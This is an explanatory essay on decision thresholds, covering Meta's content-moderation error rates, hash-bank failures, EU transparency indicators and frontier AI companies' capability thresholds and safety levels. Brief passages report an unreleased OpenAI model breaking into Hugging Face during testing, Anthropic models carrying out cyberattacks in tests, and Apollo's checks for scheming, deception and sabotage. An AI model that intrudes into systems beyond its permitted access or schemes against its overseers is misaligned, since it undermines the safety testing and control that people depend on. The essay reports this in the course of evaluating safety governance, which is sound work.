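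Meta has begun using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. This lets reviewers work further down the queue. But if a model wrongly clears a harmful post, nobody checks it unless a user reports it.

### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would require "much higher confidence" before removing content. He called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff". For less severe violations, the company would act only after a user reported the post.

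Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. To reduce mistakes, the company had since raised thresholds, switched off some of the systems that made too many errors, and added further checks before some removals.

The table shows the results from Meta's later reports. The prevalence column gives the estimated share of Facebook views that went to violating violent and graphic content. That share was 0.06–0.07% before the change.

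| Period | Mistakes | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Halved in the US | About 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Down more than 75% in the US | Higher | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affect how they label samples |
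| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, except when a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a fall of more than 75% in mistakes, but Meta was also removing much less, so the fall doesn't show that removals became more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If the same share of these removals had been wrong in both years, mistakes would still have fallen by more than half. Social Media Today made the same objection when Meta published its first worldwide precision figures.

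Those figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), are more useful because they measure a share. They suggest that precision is now at or above the top of the 80–90% range implied by the December 2024 estimate, though the two may not cover the same removals. But in the worked example, a stricter threshold raised precision from 83% to 92.5% with no change to the model. Precision alone therefore can't show whether Meta's models improved, its threshold became stricter, or both.

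Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it acted on and has people label it, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. This is a sound way to estimate wrongful removals, but it can't count missed violations because the sample includes only content Meta acted on.

Prevalence covers what stays up, but it counts views, so one viral video can outweigh thousands of posts that hardly anyone saw. The published figure for violent and graphic content roughly tripled between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes, which supports Zuckerberg's prediction, and partly to other causes, including changes in labelling. Outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributed. They would need a random sample of all posts from before and after the change, with model scores and human labels.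 They could then calculate precision and recall at any threshold.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards. That next report, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The models may well have removed more nudity, but part of the drop could come from the new method of measurement. If similar models find violations and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same posts in both tasks.

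### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Retraining a classifier can change a decision even if the threshold stays the same. A post that scores 0.97 will probably stay above a threshold of 0.80, but one that scores 0.81 might score 0.78 next time. To find out how often decisions change, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained an open model for detecting toxic text 40 times on the same data. They varied only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They dropped five versions that were less accurate than the published original, compared the other 35 on four collections of text, and then repeated the test with a second model.

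| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | 35 | 16 |
| Texts on which any two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The 34.2% is high partly because a text counts as disputed if even one of the 35 versions classifies it differently from the rest. On a typical disputed text, about five versions differed from the other 30. The 8.3% is a better guide to the effect of a platform retraining its model once, which would change about one decision in 12.

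Even that figure is probably too high for everyday posts, most of which are plainly harmless. The researchers chose four collections of texts designed to be difficult, and the original model classified only 58% to 68% of the texts correctly in three of them. The study also counted yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't show how many of the disputed texts had scores near the threshold.

Ambiguous wording explains only some of the disagreement. Versions disagreed more often about texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed about texts on which the annotators were unanimous. The rate of disagreement varied with the group a text targeted. Versions of the first model disagreed about roughly 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% of texts attacking women or men. For the second model, the rate for racist texts was more than twice the rate for texts attacking women or men.

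Equally accurate versions of a moderation model can disagree about whether to remove a post. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it is unfair even when the result is right. The comparison is slightly too harsh, because a platform normally runs one version at a time, so two people who post the same sentence on the same day should get the same decision. But the platform can't justify a removal by pointing to the model's accuracy if an equally accurate version would have left the post up. Taking a majority vote among several versions would make decisions more stable, though a vote of 18 to 17 is weak grounds for removal. A platform could also send posts the versions disagree on to human reviewers.

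Meta plans to move much of its moderation to large language models over the next few years. It reports that in one test the models were better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. The models should make fewer mistakes overall, but two equally accurate versions could still disagree about a given post.

Language models can also make the exact position of a threshold matter more. Dai and Wang found that a model asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 tends to repeat a few numbers. If a model most often answers 95, raising the removal threshold from 95 to 96 would reverse the decision on every post with that score.

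### One cartoon in a matching bank

Platforms also remove copies of images they have already judged. Meta converts a forbidden image into a string of data called a hash, stores it in a "bank", and checks new posts, and sometimes old ones, for matches. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, describes what happened when a harmless image entered one of these banks.

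In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed officers beating a man on the ground. A reviewer later mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. In January 2022, Facebook's software matched the post to the banked image and removed it. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different rule and later admitted that this decision was also wrong.

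Other people had posted the same cartoon, and 215 of them appealed. Reviewers agreed with 210, or 98%, yet the image stayed in the bank and the software kept removing it. The number of removals and successful appeals had set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta took the image out of the bank only after the Board chose the case. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

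A hash bank does not record how sure a reviewer was about a decision. She might be only 60% sure that an image breaks the rules, but the stored hash is the same as if she had been certain. When the software later finds a copy, its confidence is about whether the two images match, not whether the image should be there. The reviewer's decision in effect becomes a rule for every future copy.

Matching posts against bank entries also makes errors cluster. If a classifier removes 10,000 unrelated posts and has a 2% chance of being wrong about each, about 200 of the removals will be mistakes. If one bank entry has a 2% chance of being wrong and matches 10,000 posts, the platform makes either no mistakes or 10,000. The expected number of mistakes is 200 in both cases, but a precision figure averaged over thousands of entries won't reveal the one that is always wrong.

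The cartoon is a clear case of category persistence, because reviewers looked at individual copies 215 times but nobody reviewed the bank entry that kept triggering their removal. Meta normally requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. This rule helps prevent mistaken entries, but it doesn't correct any that are already in the bank.

A few appeals would have been enough to identify this bank entry as wrong. Suppose 95% of bank entries are correct, and that appeals succeed 10% of the time against a correct entry and 90% of the time against a wrong one. If the first three appeals all succeed, the chance that the entry is wrong rises from 5% to about 97%. A platform that suspended the entry at that point and sent it back for review would have spared most of the 210 people who had to win separate appeals. The calculation assumes that reviewers judge each appeal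 on its own merits. If they trust the bank instead, their decisions reveal little about whether the entry is correct.

The Board asked Meta to reassess entries with many successful appeals, to limit how long that takes, and to publish error rates for banked content under each policy. Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement after a small number of successful appeals. Some established banks already identified entries with many appeals within 48 hours. These measures address the fault directly, provided somebody acts on them. In the Colombian case, the alert worked but nobody acted on it.

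Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that matching is one part of a larger system and that later steps may correct earlier errors. That may often be true, but here the later step was the appeal, which corrected individual posts while the bank kept removing others.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Until the rules became more specific in July 2025, Facebook met this requirement with an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. In the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined.

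The overturn rate, the share of removals reversed on appeal, depends on how many people appeal. If software makes 1,000 automatic removals in each of two languages, with 100 mistakes in each, it is equally inaccurate in both. But if half of the wronged users appeal and win in one language and only a tenth do in the other, the overturn rates are 5% and 1%. A platform could also lower its rate by making appeals harder to file or by rejecting more of them. When Meta rejected the Colombian user's appeal, that removal counted as correct until the Oversight Board intervened.

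Facebook's reversal rates for ordinary content ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rates for all 24 languages were above the combined rate of 4.1%, probably because the combined rate includes other actions, such as the more than 105 million accounts that Facebook closed automatically. The software may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese users may appeal more often or more successfully. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, because some reversed decisions were correct and some errors are never reversed.

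Dividing successful appeals by all removals usually underestimates the share of removals that were mistakes. Facebook users in the EU made 2.25 million complaints about 23.8 million removals, and Meta restored 786,034 items, or 3.3% of those removed. From worldwide samples taken later in the year, Meta estimated that up to 10% of removals were mistakes. The two figures cover different places and dates, but the comparison suggests that appeals correct only some of the mistakes.

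Dividing reversals by appeals instead usually overstates the error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they'll win. Facebook restored 35% of the items that users complained about. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that about 30% of 165 million contested decisions were overturned across all platforms in the EU. Appeals Centre Europe (2026), an independent body that settles disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. None of these figures is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

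Facebook's report shows how uncertain the error rate of removals can be. The company removed 1.58 million items under its cybersecurity policy and received 41,393 complaints, of which 38,730 succeeded. If the only mistakes were those that users successfully complained about, the error rate was about 2.5%. If the removals users complained about were typical of all removals, it was about 94%. Both figures are rough because some complaints concern removals from earlier periods. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred removed items would settle the question, and such a high success rate for complaints is a good reason to do so.

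### The new European indicators

Platforms could previously choose how to report, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template and now requires them to report accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared those of the eight largest social media platforms.

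The three figures also reveal something about the posts a platform tested. If they all describe the same set, the share of that set that broke the rules must be

(1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The top line is the share of posts the software got wrong, and the bottom line is the number of errors per violating post. The last column below shows the result of applying this formula to the published figures.

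| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% at most |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

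The platforms can't have measured the same thing. Facebook's figures look like the worked example with a threshold of 0.80, where violations were rare, accuracy rounded to 1.00 and software missed almost half of the violations. TikTok's figures fit a set in which nearly every post broke the rules, such as posts that its systems had already flagged. High recall on such a set reveals little about how many violations the systems never flagged. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

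Part of the problem is the template, which specifies recall "for automatically removed content" even though recall depends on the violations that software failed to remove. YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean its software caught 15 in every 10,000 violating posts. The figure more likely reflects an unusual choice of what to count than a system that hardly works.

Even so, a platform that reports both recall and precision gives overseers more information than Meta's voluntary reports do. Facebook's recall of 0.52 indicates how much its automated systems miss, and if a higher threshold raised precision but lowered recall, the next report should show it. The regulation also requires platforms to explain how they calculated each figure. But it requires only a "qualitative description" of the settings of automated systems, so a platform can comply without disclosing whether it removes posts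 at 0.50 or 0.80.

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. The reports are also difficult to check against individual decisions. Platforms must send each decision to a public EU database, and the totals should match those in the reports. Excluding ads, YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 of them in the database.

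## Capability thresholds and safety levels for frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, also sort those models into categories. A company tests a new model, asks experts what the results mean, and decides whether the model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Unlike a moderation classifier, which gives every post a score, this process doesn't have to produce a probability. The same company builds the model, sets the threshold and assigns the category.

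### What the levels mean

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

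Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, uses "ASL" only for protections that already exist. It has four capability thresholds. The first two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. For each threshold, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about safety, because Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models that don't exist yet.

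OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

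Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower "alert thresholds" on its tests, so that a model triggers a warning before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. The gap gives the company time to prepare, provided capabilities don't pass both thresholds between two rounds of testing.

### From tests to a level

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without finding that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons capable of mass casualties.

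Automated tests of biological knowledge came first. They take few resources to run, and a low enough score can show that a model is below the capability threshold, but some of Opus 4's scores were too high to show this. Biosecurity specialists also questioned the model themselves.

Anthropic then ran a trial, described in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans scored an average of 25% in the group that had only the internet and 63% in the group that also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk.

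The result was on the acceptable side, but the trial was too small to be reassuring. Each group had about ten people, and the system card gives both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. Shifting the two averages by that much in opposite directions gives a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. It is also unclear how well a score for a written plan predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

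The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold, so it applied the safeguards and said it had not determined whether the model had passed it. The safeguards included tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and classifiers that block dangerous conversations. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had raised the average score to 42% and stayed at ASL-2.

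### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology. Its test for High was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it turned on the safeguards as a precaution.

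Weighing how bad each possible error would be supports this kind of caution. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 19 times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. A model with a 6% chance of being dangerous should then get the same protections as one with a 90% chance, so a company that only needs to choose the protections doesn't need a more precise estimate than "cannot rule out".

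A health ministry deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks would respond very differently to a probability of 6% than to one of 90%. Neither "cannot rule out" nor "has reached" comes with a probability, and the first phrase depends partly on the quality of the tests. A company with poor tests could rule out very little, just as a cautious flood zone would be widest along rivers without gauges.

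Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before acting, Astra would have stayed under weaker controls for more than three additional weeks.

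A company that underestimates a model may also fail to collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring wasn't running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

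Researchers can check a language model's stated confidence against thousands of questions with known answers, but a company decides only a few times a year whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If the safeguards work, the harm that would prove a model dangerous never happens. A company could at least record how many of its "cannot rule out" findings later became "has reached". That would test its consistency more than its calibration, because the company makes both judgements.

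### When the tests stopped helping

By early 2026, Anthropic's tests of whether its models could automate AI research had become too easy. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of the automated tests, so a high score could no longer show whether a model was just below the threshold or well past it. In February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

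The company relied heavily on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed how Anthropic used its staff survey in its February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had another reason to doubt the survey from its own 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

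A larger survey would fix only some of this. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, we can reasonably conclude that fewer than about 17% of their colleagues would say yes. But that result only describes opinion at Anthropic. The staff use the same tools and talk to each other, so if some are wrong about the model, others are likely to be wrong in the same way.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because by then its own tests and the absence of any public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. The conclusion and the evidence for it can differ in quality, and a published level shows only the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

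To compensate for its doubts, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

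Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company does little about a danger that five companies are creating. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving ahead, because that is when pausing puts a company at a disadvantage. Each company can also make the same argument about the others, which leaves none of them committed to pausing.

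The new policy keeps some commitments to delay. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. Another applies if there is "strong evidence" that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Because these conditions require evidence about competitors, uncertainty about them counts against a delay, whereas under the old policy uncertainty about a model counted in favour of more protection. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

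OpenAI had loosened its own policy a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, would now consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model. A critique on an online forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the new version wasn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

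The critique looks prescient, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, within two weeks of its first possible Critical finding. But OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra and paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is moving from fixed responses to written arguments. These can fit a new model much better than a list drawn up years earlier, but they make it harder for an outsider to say that a company has broken its rules.

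### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed three times in 2026, while its models were approaching it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic finds that Opus 4.6 can't fully automate entry-level research |
| 24 February | A new definition asks whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 2 April | Anthropic specifies that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
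| 8 July | It excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |
| August | Its public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic finds that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold, based on the models it expects |

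The current definition gives two ways to meet the threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year, measured by computing power and better algorithms combined, doubling the rate means they grow 81-fold in a year.

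The April clarification mattered because researchers can become far more productive before progress doubles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to become about ten times as productive for it to double. Some progress comes from extra computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the output of labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

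A factor of two in productivity would therefore have come much earlier. Anthropic's choice is defensible, since the company is worried about AI that improves too quickly to control. It says the threshold has been difficult to define and that the April changes mostly clarified what it meant. But a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it can't expect outsiders to simply trust its motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new definitions for two thresholds since the previous report, so the two reports' findings on those thresholds are based on different definitions.

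The August finding shows how much a category can hide near its boundary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just below two and stated that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

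METR later made its own estimate from an index of benchmark results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytic choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution, there was a roughly 40% chance that the true figure exceeded two.

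If a model has a 40% chance of being past a threshold, "not yet" and "plausibly crossed" are both fair descriptions. Which one becomes official depends on where the policy puts the burden of proof. Under the policy that applied to Opus 4, Anthropic had to show that a model was far from the threshold, so a 40% chance would have triggered safeguards. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed what it calls an "early warning threshold". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded from the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

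The two November announcements are compatible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the first covers only Mythos 5.2, while the second rests on a forecast of Anthropic's future progress. The difference matters because Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no current model has, then on a literal reading the requirement doesn't apply yet.

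### Whether a level ever comes down

There is no clear public example of any of the three companies lowering a released model's level. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if later evidence showed that Opus 4 did not need them. In its current policy, it promises to maintain or improve them. Lowering an older model's level soon became less important as newer models arrived, since a company has little reason to spend months showing that an old model needs less protection when its successor is more capable.

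Credit rating agencies deliberately make ratings hard to change, but they do move them both up and down. AI companies haven't published what evidence would justify moving a model to a lower safety level. Instead, they have changed what the levels require. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the capability, at the level first considered, didn't need ASL-3 protections. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from a few employees who might steal one. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic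 had to meet it.

A safety level can stay in force while some of its protections are off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap of about 11 months in this filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The contractors were presumably much less dangerous than the general public, but anyone who knew only that ASL-3 was in force would have assumed the filters were on.

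SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August after its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. Neither label has a stated probability, so people outside the company can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

### Lines in law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided judging capability directly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

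A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10²⁵ to train on 17 trillion. Only the second model is above the 10²⁵ threshold, though the two would be almost indistinguishable in use.

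California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

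| Line | How well it tracks risk | How easy it is to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, in company policies | Directly, if the tests are good | Hard, and often requires private evidence |
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well over time | Fairly easy from the developer's records |
| Annual revenue | Hardly at all | Easy from audited accounts |

Compute is a useful first filter because more of it usually produces a more capable model, and a developer knows the figure before testing the model. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below a 10²⁵ threshold. A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to more capable models over time, much as a credit score of 620 came to indicate a different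 chance of default.

Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, so a revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms the paperwork. But if two companies train identical models above California's compute threshold, and one earns $490 million and the other $510 million, only the second has to publish a framework, even though the first company's model is no safer.

A model above the EU's compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. After six months, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation if it has new reasons. This is a more explicit way to remove a classification than the companies' own policies offer.

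The laws and the company levels can now put the same model in different categories. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the California and EU rules. The company says there that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. California's law also gives company policies some legal weight, since a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

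### What evaluators inside the companies can see

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have had much closer access to some of this evidence. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

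This let METR report a range where Anthropic's public report had given a category. METR thought capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. Including other developers' models in the analysis reduced the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, which gave METR a reason to doubt its results. Either Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are.

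METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore have a second opinion from people with less reason to favour Anthropic, but they still have to take much of it on trust.

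METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). This access can reveal risks in models the public doesn't know about. The companies again approved which private information METR could disclose.

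OpenAI began a similar programme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Apollo had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo looked for strategic deception, hidden pursuit of other goals, and sabotage, and compared the model with earlier pre-release versions. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity doesn't measure any of these behaviours, because it describes what a model can do, not what it tends to do.

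## Who answers for the threshold

An AI company that builds a model, sets the threshold and assigns the level has nobody else to blame if the level is wrong. In most of the other cases, different people do these jobs, so each can blame another when a category is wrong. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about part of this problem, namely whether the person who supplies the evidence should also decide when there is enough of it.

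### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be far surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work, whether or not they notice. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

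The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, an inspector should pass it only when the chance that it is safe exceeds 99.9%. If wrongly passing the buckles is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, 90% is enough. Scientists often use a conventional cutoff instead, such as the 5% significance level. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about it.

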